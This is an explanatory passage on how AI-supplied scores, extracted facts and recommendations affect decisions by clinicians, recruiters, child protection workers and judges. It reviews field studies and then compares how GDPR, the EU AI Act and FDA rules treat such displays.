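The person's own accuracy matters too. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and compared people working with AI to the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would be 2.3 points behind.

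This is a demanding comparison, because a combination can fall short of the AI alone and still be much better than the person alone. Lai and Tan's participants improved from 51% to 75% accuracy when they saw the model's verdict and its stated accuracy, but the model alone reached 87%. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than people, and did better than people alone where people were better than the AI. In the vehicle experiment, the students and the aid were about equally accurate on their own and did better together.

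When the AI is much more accurate than the person using it, deciding against its recommendation is more likely to do harm than good. Withholding the recommendation then leads to worse decisions, because she can't tell when she is deciding against it. When the person is at least as accurate as the AI, its output can help her catch some of her own mistakes, and evidence may do this as well as a recommendation.

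Most of these participants also lacked private information, meaning relevant facts that the model didn't have. In theory, showing people quantities helps mainly because they can combine them with such information. In the hotel experiment, the crowd workers read the same reviews that the model analysed. The orthopaedists saw an X-ray but couldn't ask the patient where it hurt. In the fact-checking experiment, people said they had used their own knowledge in only 20% of decisions. The experiments therefore mainly tested how well people interpret and combine information that the model already had, a task that formulas usually do better than people. A fairer test of showing only quantities would give people relevant facts that the model lacks.

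Another difference is whether people can check the evidence. In the fact-checking experiment, people used 36% of the wrong verdicts, while those who saw a prediction in the house-price experiment agreed with 74% of the wrong predictions. Part of this gap comes from the tasks, because people checking a claim could avoid deciding by choosing "do more research", an option that people guessing a house price didn't have. But people who doubted a verdict could also read the documents, whereas the house-price experiment gave people nothing to consult if they doubted the weight for a house's age. People can check extracted quantities in a similar way to the verdicts if the display links each quantity to its source.

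Checking the evidence slowed people down in only one of the two experiments. In the word puzzles, people took 48.5 seconds per decision with evidence alone, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation, and they were no more accurate. In the house-price experiment, the groups took about the same time. Neither experiment put people under the kind of time pressure that pilots face in icing conditions.

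Expertise had no consistent effect. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge didn't affect the criterion. They take this to mean that expertise doesn't protect people from being influenced by a recommendation, although their participants were members of the public. Among the radiologists diagnosing masses around the eye, the most senior group improved from 41% to 77% with similar images, while the board-certified group below them fell from 59% to 53%, which could be due to chance.

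In the 2024 experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, six of the ten specialists became more accurate after seeing similar cases, but none of the six residents did. The residents started out more accurate and changed their minds less often, yet they rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did. A hospital that chose its display by asking doctors what they found helpful could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

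## What has happened in hospitals, firms and public agencies?

Laboratory experiments can measure whether people choose the right answer, but hospitals and child protection agencies also want to know whether patients or children do better. Studies in these workplaces may report that the machine's measurement was accurate, that the professional's decision changed, or that the person affected was better off. These results are easy to confuse, but an accurate measurement doesn't guarantee a changed decision, and neither guarantees that anyone benefits.

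In an invented example, a hospital starts using a more accurate measurement of ejection fraction for 1,000 heart patients. The new values differ noticeably from the old ones in 200 patients, but only 20 patients cross the 35% cut-off for considering a defibrillator. Ten of those receive a different treatment, which prevents one death. A study of the measurements would have 200 differences to analyse, while a study of deaths would have one. This is probably why researchers test accuracy far more often than effects on patients' health.

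### Heart scans

In the trial by He and colleagues, cardiologists corrected a model's draft of the ejection fraction less often than they corrected a sonographer's. The model handled the first two of the four stages of automation, the cardiologist set the final value, and the trial did not cover treatment decisions.

The cardiologists' attitudes to AI probably had little influence on the result, because they usually could not tell whether the draft came from the model or a sonographer. They guessed correctly for 32% of the scans and wrongly for 24%, and said they were unsure about the rest. The model saved sonographers an average of 131 seconds per scan and cardiologists 8 seconds.

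The model's advantage depended on image quality. On good images, the cardiologists' final values differed from the model's drafts by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 for the sonographers' drafts. On poor images, the averages were 4.2 and 4.3. The researchers excluded 274 scans that were too unclear for a sonographer to outline, so the trial doesn't show how the model would handle the worst scans.

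The trial also had no true value against which to test either draft. In about half of the scans, the final value differed by more than 5% from the one another cardiologist had reported earlier (50.1% with the model's drafts and 54.5% with the sonographers'). The trial showed that a model's draft changes what cardiologists write down. It couldn't show whether any patient was better off, because the scans dated from 2019 and the hospital had already used the earlier reports in the patients' care.

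Later work has extended the evidence on accuracy to more quantities. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a review from August 2026, describes a test on 602 studies in which a model measured 23 features of the heart. The model disagreed with any one human reader less than three readers disagreed with one another. In a pilot with 40 sets of images, some of poor quality, the model's ejection fractions also agreed closely with a cardiologist's, but neither result concerns patients' treatment or health.

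### Finding patients for clinical trials

Clinical trial staff often have to read patient records one at a time to find people who meet the criteria for enrolment. Unlu and colleagues developed RECTIFIER, which uses a language model to answer questions about a patient's notes, and tested it at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. HealthDay (2025) reports that the randomised test took place within a heart-failure trial and included 4,476 patients. Screening with RECTIFIER identified 20.4% of patients as eligible, compared with 12.7% for manual screening, according to Journal for Clinical Studies' *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*. More patients also enrolled with RECTIFIER than with manual screening.

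If the two groups were equal in size, staff using RECTIFIER found about 170 more patients than staff screening manually. Random assignment should have put about the same number of suitable patients in each group, so the manual screeners had probably overlooked some or not reached them yet.

According to POZ, RECTIFIER read the notes and assessed the criteria, and people then screened the patients again before counting them as eligible. The staff had little to weigh, because a trial's protocol states which criteria a patient must meet, and a complete set of answers about those criteria is practically a recommendation. So the result is weak evidence about decisions such as bail, where a judge has to decide how much each fact should count.

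*The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that RECTIFIER was 97.9% to 100% accurate on 13 criteria, compared with 91.7% to 100% for study staff. Even so, a system that is right 99% of the time on each of 13 criteria would get all 13 right for only 88% of patients if its errors were independent. Wrong rejections, like other omissions, are harder to catch than wrong acceptances.

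Enrolling more patients speeds up research, but any benefit to those patients depends on what the heart-failure trial offered them. According to Mass General Brigham, Unlu and two other researchers reported that they had recently acquired equity in a company called AIwithCare.

Smaller studies have found similar results. *Translating evidence into practice* compared manual screening with an adapted version of TrialGPT, another language-model system, on 55 patients, 11 of whom were eligible. TrialGPT found nine of the eligible patients and wrongly accepted three others, while the manual screeners found four and wrongly accepted one. Someone checking TrialGPT's suggestions would have found five more eligible patients but would also have had to reject two more ineligible ones.

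According to Oncology News' *Human–AI collaboration improves accuracy of oncology clinical trial pre-screening*, Parikh and colleagues (2026) found that research staff screened cancer patients for clinical trials more accurately with AI than without it. The study used old records, so it measured accuracy but not enrolment. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* reports that TrialGPT reduced screening time by 42.6% in a user study, but that nobody has yet shown such gains in routine work.

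### Skin lesions and sepsis

In the heart and recruitment trials, a machine did the measuring or reading instead of people. Other researchers gave clinicians several kinds of AI output to see which helped most.

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose skin lesions from pictures, using different aids. One aid gave a probability for each possible diagnosis, and another showed similar images with known diagnoses. The clinicians always chose the diagnosis themselves. The probabilities improved their accuracy more than the similar images did, but deliberately faulty AI output misled even experts.

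This result favours scores over one kind of evidence, in a task where the model had the same picture as the clinician. It does not show how clinicians would have done with named quantities, such as a lesion's diameter or number of colours.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied decisions about treating sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give, whether to add vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and when to remove excess fluid with diuretics. There is no single right answer, and the guidelines leave much of this to judgement.

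After observing six intensive-care teams on their rounds, the researchers asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four patients from a hospital database. Each physician had an AI display for three of the patients and none for the fourth. For every patient, a model found the 100 most similar earlier cases, and the displays used these cases in different ways:

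- One listed the features that were most typical or most unusual compared with the similar cases.
- Others gave the risk of death or of needing a vasopressor, and some versions let the physician see how the risk differed between treatments.
- Another showed how often earlier clinicians had chosen each treatment.
- The simplest recommended a treatment.

The stage at which the machine stopped varied between displays, but the physician always chose the treatment. The list of features is a form of highlighting and comes closest to support that provides only quantities.

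For one patient, the list flagged a history of heart-valve disease, which is normally a reason to be careful with fluids, but her latest heart scan showed none. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for further evidence and concluded that the old problem had resolved and she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave her more than a litre. The flag seems to have helped because it prompted the physicians to resolve a contradiction in the record. Typical features did not visibly influence any of the physicians.

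A very high or low risk score made physicians more confident in a plan they already had. A moderate score led some of them to give a small amount of fluid and watch how the patient responded before deciding whether to give more.

Merely mentioning a treatment could also influence the decision. For another patient, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw a display that mentioned diuretics considered giving them, and nine of the 12 did. Only one of the six physicians who worked without AI considered diuretics. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best. It fits Miller's argument that a recommendation fixes attention on one option. A display of features alone avoids this influence, but it can't remind a physician of a useful treatment she has overlooked.

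Each display produced only five or six decisions per patient, and the researchers analysed the physicians' reasoning but did not grade their plans. The study shows that features, scores and recommendations can affect decisions differently, but it does not show which leads to better treatment.

### Job interviews

A machine can also collect evidence by interviewing people. A recruitment company working with Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) replaced some of its human interviewers with an AI that spoke to applicants. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview alongside a standardised test and decided whom to hire. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the company automated information gathering and left assessment and decisions to people.

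*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the company received 70,884 applications and that the researchers randomly assigned 67,056 of them. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applicants assigned directly to an AI or a human interviewer. The other 13,396 could choose between the two, and nearly four in five of them picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

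Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) quotes findings that, contrary to professional recruiters' predictions, applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be working there after 30 days.

All three percentages refer to everyone who applied. Since 18% more people started a job and 17% more were still there a month later, the share of starters who stayed was almost unchanged. If the AI interviews had only made recruiters less strict, the additional employees would probably have been less suitable and left sooner. The recruiters apparently found a larger number of suitable people among the same applicants, though one month is a short time in which to judge this.

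The benefit to applicants as a whole is less certain. If the company had a fixed number of vacancies, some offers to the AI group may have come at the expense of other applicants. Suppose it had 100 jobs to fill from two groups of equal size. If 53 went to applicants the AI interviewed and 47 to the rest, AI interviews would appear to raise hiring by about 13%, although no additional person had found work.

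Technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's notes as a human-led interview, according to eWeek. Machine-collected evidence can therefore shift work to the person who evaluates it. Some of the benefit may have come from this longer review rather than from the interviews themselves.

The 2026 version of the paper calls the AI agents "information-collection technologies", which fits the design. Only the interviewer differed between the groups, as the researchers had planned when they registered the experiment. They didn't test whether recruiters would have chosen better or worse with the AI's own rating of each applicant.

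### Child protection workers who wanted to see the factors

In the United States, child protection screeners read reports, often from teachers or doctors, and decide whether to send an investigator to the family. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 screeners in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score. A model used 461 features, such as the parents' ages and earlier referrals, to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, and gave the risk as a number from 1 to 20. A team of screeners decided whether to investigate.

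When teams tried the score on past referrals, they often ignored it when it disagreed with their own view. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. Screeners normally spent five to ten minutes on each case, much of it listing the factors that raised or lowered the risk and weighing them against each other. Zytek and colleagues therefore designed Sibyl, whose main display listed the same kind of factors, each with its value and a coloured bar showing how far it had moved the score up or down.

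Thirteen screeners tried Sibyl in a total of 73 case analyses. They rated the list of factors helpful in 91.8% of the analyses, compared with 20.5% for information about earlier children with the same score and 16.4% for a tool for testing how the score would change if a fact were different. The screeners had already objected to a display of similar cases because they feared it would lead them to judge one family by what had happened to another.

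The screeners' comments led to several changes. The researchers cut Sibyl's list of more than 400 factors, many of which had no effect on the score, to ten, with an option to see the rest. They combined overlapping entries, such as the child's age in years and a separate line for each age group. They also replaced labels such as "child has siblings: false" with plain statements.

Even a clear list could confuse the screeners when it described the model instead of the family. In one case, a bar showed that the parents' missing dates of birth had lowered the risk, which a screener found impossible to believe. In another example, from *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021), three earlier referrals can reduce a child's score because the average child in the database has had more.

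Sibyl always showed screeners the score as well as the quantities, so it is not quantities-only support. The researchers used real descriptions of the alleged abuse but generated the other data artificially, so there were no real outcomes for judging the screeners' decisions. The 91.8% therefore measures what screeners liked. Zewe reported in 2021 that the team planned to use real cases to test Sibyl's effect on decisions.

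### A risk score that may have protected children

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a score of the same kind in a working agency, also in Colorado. For 17 months from November 2020, they randomized by household whether the score was available when a team of about five workers discussed a report. The trial included 4,681 children. Workers could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child but no explanation of it, and they decided for themselves whether to investigate. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the discussions in which it was available.

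The display also showed the probability of removal from home, which was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The workers seem to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20.

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to find out whether the children were better off. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as visits for injuries or exposure to drugs, into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children for whom the score was available (*p* = 0.046). Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from 0.17 to 0.13 per child, but this was not quite significant at the usual level (*p* = 0.068).

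This study comes closer than any other described here to showing that the people served did better, but the evidence is not conclusive. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. All six decreased, but no single decrease was significant at the 5% level. A simple count of the relevant visits fell by 13% (*p* = 0.10). The score also had no detectable effect on how often people reported the children again. A fault prevented workers from seeing the score for 11% of the children assigned to it, and those children did about as well as those in the control group, which supports the main result.

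Workers investigated about 30% of reports, and having the score did not increase that share or the rate at which they investigated children with high scores. But they apparently chose different families. With the score, they found injuries in about 11% of the children they investigated, compared with 6% without it. Measuring only how closely they followed the score would have missed this difference. The children they decided not to investigate also had less harm recorded later, which suggests that the workers had become better at recognising which reports they could safely leave.

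Private information helps explain this pattern. The model used the family's history but not the new allegation, which the workers heard in full before they looked at the score. A child with no history can have a low score even when the allegation is serious enough that state law requires an investigation. A family can also have a high score when the agency has just investigated it, so another visit would add little.

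Notes from the discussions show that workers with the score more often mentioned the family's makeup and what had changed over time. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty recorded in the notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score gave workers a quick summary of the history and let them concentrate on what the new report added. They admit that seeing a score, whatever its value, may have reminded workers to consider the history.

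The trial also addressed the common fear that such scores increase the surveillance of disadvantaged families. Without the score, workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children, but with it they investigated both groups at similar rates. The sample contained only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

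### What the studies compared

| Study | What the machine supplied | Comparison | Main result measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Ejection fraction | A sonographer's measurement | Changes to the value |
| Unlu and colleagues | Answers about eligibility | Manual screening | Patients found and enrolled |
| Tschandl and colleagues | Probabilities or similar images | Each other | Correct diagnoses |
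| Sivaraman and colleagues | Features, risk scores or recommendations | Each other and no AI | Reasoning and plans |
| Jabarian and Henkel | An interview | A human-led interview | Offers, starts and retention |
| Zytek and colleagues | A score with its factors | Other explanations of the score | Screeners' opinions |
| Grimon and Mills | A score | No score | Investigations and hospital visits |

Only the sepsis study compares features with scores directly, and it doesn't measure which decisions were better. The trials of heart scans, recruitment for clinical trials and job interviews compare information from a machine with information people gathered without it. They support letting a machine collect or measure the evidence, but none of them compared this with showing people a machine's score.

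The child protection trial comes closest to a field test of what a score adds to the underlying quantities. Workers in both groups could look up nearly all the information that the model used, and the group with the score appears to have done better. But the control group had to search for the history in several databases during a short meeting. A list of earlier referrals, with the date and result of each, might have drawn the workers' attention to the history just as well, but it would have taken longer to read than a single number, leaving less time to discuss the new allegation.

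## Who answers for the decision, and what does the law say?

Parents may ask a child protection agency why it investigated them, and an inquiry may ask who missed the danger if the agency didn't investigate and a child was later harmed. Supporters of showing workers only the extracted quantities argue that a worker who weighed specific facts can answer for her decision in either case, whereas one who followed a score can do little more than cite it.

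### Reasons that other people can check

Suppose that an agency receives a report about a two-year-old, and a language model reads the family's file. One version of the software displays a risk score of 17 out of 20. Another version displays five facts:

- The agency has received three earlier reports, the latest on 4 March.
- One earlier investigation found neglect.
- The youngest child is two.
- A hospital treated the child for a broken arm in May.
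- Nobody from the agency has visited the home since March.

A decision is contestable when the person it affects can dispute it in a way that could change it. A worker who sees the facts can tell the parents that she is investigating because the child broke an arm in May and nobody has visited since March. The mother can reply that the hospital treated a cousin with the same name. Anyone with access to the hospital's records can check this, and if the mother is right, the worker loses one of her two reasons for investigating.

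The mother can't tell from a score of 17 whether the broken arm counted. She would have to find out which facts the model used, correct the wrong one and persuade the agency to run the model again.

But a public formula can be easier to contest than a person's judgement. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a checklist that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013 to predict which defendants would miss a court date or face another arrest before trial. Each risk factor added points, and the total placed the defendant in a low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24) risk group. Suppose a man with 14 points shows that an entry worth 2 points belongs to somebody else. His total falls to 12, which moves him to the moderate group, and anyone can check the sum.

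If a child protection worker learns that one of the five facts behind her decision is wrong, she can say that the other four would have been enough, and nobody can prove otherwise. Her stated reasons may not be the ones that persuaded her. Showing named quantities makes a mistake in the evidence easier to find and correct, but it doesn't reveal how much the mistake affected the decision.

### Judgements built into the list

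Whoever designs the display also makes judgements about the family. "Three earlier reports" counts every report, confirmed or not, so a family with a hostile neighbour can have three without having done anything wrong. "Nobody has visited since March" describes an omission by the agency but can seem to count against the parents.

The mother can prove that an entry is false, but she will find it much harder to argue that a true entry doesn't belong on the list, or that the list should mention the grandmother who moved in to help. Yet the choice of what to list can also influence the worker's decision.

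A recommendation contains all of these judgements and adds another about how much risk justifies action. In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money. About 90% of defendants were in those two groups, but judges had previously released only 32% of all defendants on such terms. Albright calculated that a recommendation matching the judges' existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14. The risk scores were compatible with either threshold, so the choice between them was a policy decision.

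Removing the recommendation returns that decision to the judge. The designer still decides which facts are relevant, but if the list is the same for every case, a court or newspaper can examine that choice once and publish its objections.

### Blame for errors nobody could see

People sometimes blame an operator for a failure that she had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

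Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that American regulations hold pilots legally responsible for an aircraft even while software controls almost everything it does.

Memex 1.1, a blog that carries a newspaper column on Elish's work, gives the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as another example. During the accident there in 1979, the operators needed to know whether a relief valve had closed, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the control system had cut power to it. When the light went out, they assumed the valve had closed, although it had stuck open.

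"Injuries on record: none" has a similar weakness. It means that the software found no injuries, but a busy worker may take it to mean that there were none. Suppose she handles 500 files a year, which include 50 injured children, and the software misses five of them. She could find those five only by reading every file for which the software reported no injuries, which would take weeks.

If one of those five children is hurt again, investigators who already know about the injury will find it in the file within minutes. The worker had access to the file, and the agency's records will show that a person made the decision. If she had seen a low score, she could at least say that she was reassured by it. Removing the score can therefore expose her to more blame, even though she was no better able to detect the error.

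It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they control. The worker controls how she weighs the facts, and she should answer for that. The agency chose the software and decided how much time she has for each file, so it and its supplier should answer for errors she had no realistic chance of catching.

### Does a recommendation shift the blame?

A change in Kentucky law in June 2011 let Albright study whether blame influences decisions. Both before and after the change, a court employee telephoned a judge within 24 hours of an arrest and described the case, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. The employee could tell the judge the defendant's risk level even before the change. The new law added the recommendation for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but did not change how risk was calculated. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight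 risk".

This recommendation followed directly from a risk level that judges could already learn, so it should have changed nothing if recommendations influence judges only by informing them. Albright's alternative theory is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well outside. A judge who followed a recommendation can share the blame for a visible mistake with the legislature.

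An invented example shows how this could change a decision. Suppose that requiring money leads to detention half of the time, and that the judge counts a detention as a loss of 1. The expected loss from requiring money is then 0.5. If she releases the defendant without requiring money, there is a 15% chance of misconduct, and she counts the blame for that as a loss of 5, so the expected loss is 0.75. She therefore requires money. If a recommendation reduces the loss from blame to 3, the expected loss from release falls to 0.45 and she releases him, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

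Albright compared about 131,000 cases. After the change, judges released low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money more often, up 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%. Judges' decisions showed no similar change for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation.

A narrower comparison uses only defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk, whose scores differ little. Before the law took effect, judges were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be lenient with defendants just below the cut-off than with those just above it. Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 points. The increase of 6.2 points is large, because judges were lenient with only 16% of the defendants just above the cut-off.

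The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which complicates the comparison. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The label changed leniency there by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation itself raised leniency near the upper cut-off by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or roughly 30% to 40%.

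Albright also examined people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom any judge would recognise as low risk without a label. Leniency towards them rose by about 15 percentage points from a baseline of 66%.

The evidence that the recommendation changed decisions is stronger than the evidence that it did so by shifting blame, which Albright inferred without measuring how much blame judges expected. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature and they thought they should respect its policy. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright's direct evidence on blame consists of anecdotes, such as reports that New York judges told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

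If the blame theory is right, quantities-only support has a drawback that its supporters rarely mention. A judge who sees only the facts carries the full blame for any visible mistake, so she has a reason to detain people she believes are safe. In child protection, leaving a child in danger is the visible mistake, while a needless investigation rarely makes the news. Workers who carry all the responsibility may therefore investigate more families than they think is justified. A recommendation can counteract this caution, but it can also push people towards whatever its author prefers.

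### The same facts, different decisions

Two workers can see the same five facts and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose each is right in 80% of cases and their mistakes are independent. They are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they agree in 68%. For the other 32% of families, the outcome depends on which worker handles the case. A formula that is also right 80% of the time would give every family with the same facts the same answer.

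Bail judges differ in this way even when they have a formula to follow. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed risk assessments. The reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates. This need not contradict Albright's result, because Albright measured whether judges required money, and many defendants go free by paying it. A large change in bail conditions therefore need not change the number of people in jail by as much.

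*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. If the display showed no score, such judges would have to rely on their own judgement in every case, and it would be harder for anyone to notice that their judgement added nothing.

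Individual judgement can also be biased. The Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills gave some evidence of this in how workers treated low-risk Black children.

A formula that gives unconfirmed reports too much weight makes that mistake for every family. Workers who disagree may know different things about the cases. But when workers' decisions differ at random, a worker's ability to explain her decision doesn't make it fair to a family that a colleague would have left alone.

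### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most uses of personal data by companies and public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person explicitly consents. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

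The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (Case C-634/21, 2023) limits an organisation's ability to avoid Article 22 by having a computer produce the score and a person make the decision. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

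The Court disagreed. It held that producing a probability of repayment is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on that probability to establish, implement or end a contract. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's action counted as a decision, because the customer would have to ask the bank to explain a calculation that only SCHUFA understood.

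*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, notes that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. Michalsons, another law firm, reports that the case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception for credit scoring.

The legal status of a score therefore depends partly on how people use it. The same number could be an automated decision at a bank that follows it nearly every time, but only a piece of evidence at a bank that often departs from it. The judgment concerned a probability, which a list of extracted facts doesn't contain. The Court's reasoning might still apply when a single fact settles the outcome, for example if a lender rejected everyone whose file showed a missed payment, but the Court has not had to decide this.

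Other parts of the GDPR apply whether or not a decision is automated. Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate personal data, such as a record of a hospital visit that was actually a cousin's. The mother could not easily prove a score of 17 wrong, because it is a forecast. She could correct the facts behind it, but only if she knew what they were.

### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

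The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must also do at least one of the following:

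- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that a person will make.

The exemption seems to fit tools that show decision-makers only extracted quantities. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, list turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. A model does this when it copies dates and events from a case file into a table.

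But a system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by analysing or predicting her health, reliability or behaviour. A risk score for a parent is clearly profiling. Entries in the same table could differ in this respect, since "three earlier reports" only restates the file, while "uncooperative with services" evaluates the mother. Selecting the five facts that a model ranks as most predictive of harm would also come close to profiling.

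The requirement about material influence creates another difficulty, because an agency buys an extraction system to improve its decisions, and a display that changed none of them would be of little use. A supplier can argue that the worker's judgement, not the table, determines the outcome. That argument is convincing if the table saves her from searching a file she would have read anyway, but less so if she never opens the file. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market.

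For systems that remain high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, particularly if it provides "information or recommendations". That wording seems to cover systems that give information without advice. Article 14 does not require a supplier to hide a score, as long as people can understand and overrule it.

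These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Measurements and medical devices in the United States

American law on medical software asks whether a program is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition in 2016. A program for health professionals qualifies only if it meets all four conditions of section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

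1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

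The first condition excludes most image-based systems that supply quantities to doctors. The FDA counts measuring a structure in an image as analysing the image. A program that outlines the heart in an ultrasound video and reports an ejection fraction of 40% is therefore a device, even if it gives no advice.

Once such a result is in the patient's record, other software can generally treat it as medical information. FDA's examples include a single blood pressure reading and the findings in a radiologist's report. Repeated measurements can still fail the first condition. One glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern, as are five consecutive intervals between heartbeats.

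Until January 2026, FDA interpreted the third condition narrowly, which made it hard for software to offer a single recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance isn't legally binding, so FDA could change this enforcement policy without any change in the statute.

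One of FDA's examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA would still regulate this software if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours, because a doctor would have too little time to check the reasoning. FDA also regulates software that uses daily readings, such as heart rate, to predict a hospital stay for heart failure.

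In the ultrasound example, the program that measures an ejection fraction of 40% is certainly a device. A second program takes that recorded value, along with the patient's age and blood tests, and calculates a 20% chance of a hospital stay within a year. This second program might not face enforcement. American law can therefore regulate a measurement more strictly than a score calculated from it. This makes some sense, because a doctor can check the second program's inputs in the record but can't easily tell whether the first program traced the heart correctly.

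For software to meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends telling doctors which inputs it used, how its developers tested it and which values are missing, with the most relevant information first to avoid overload. In one FDA example, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. FDA classes it as a device because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or the variables that most influenced its suggestions.

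The FDA therefore expects doctors to see the evidence alongside a recommendation, and does not favour showing the evidence alone. It warns of automation bias, meaning that people follow wrong advice or fail to act because nothing prompted them. A display without a recommendation avoids the first error but does not prevent the second.

### One file under each set of rules

The two displays of the child protection file would have the following status if agencies in the EU and the United States used them.

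| Rule | Score of 17 out of 20 | Five extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May apply if workers draw strongly on the score | Probably doesn't apply |
| GDPR, Article 16 | The mother can correct the inputs if she can find out what they are | She can correct any entry |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | No exemption, because the score is profiling | Exemption possible |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 if the use is listed | Applies from then only if the use is listed and the exemption fails |
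| FDA's device rules | Do not apply | Do not apply |

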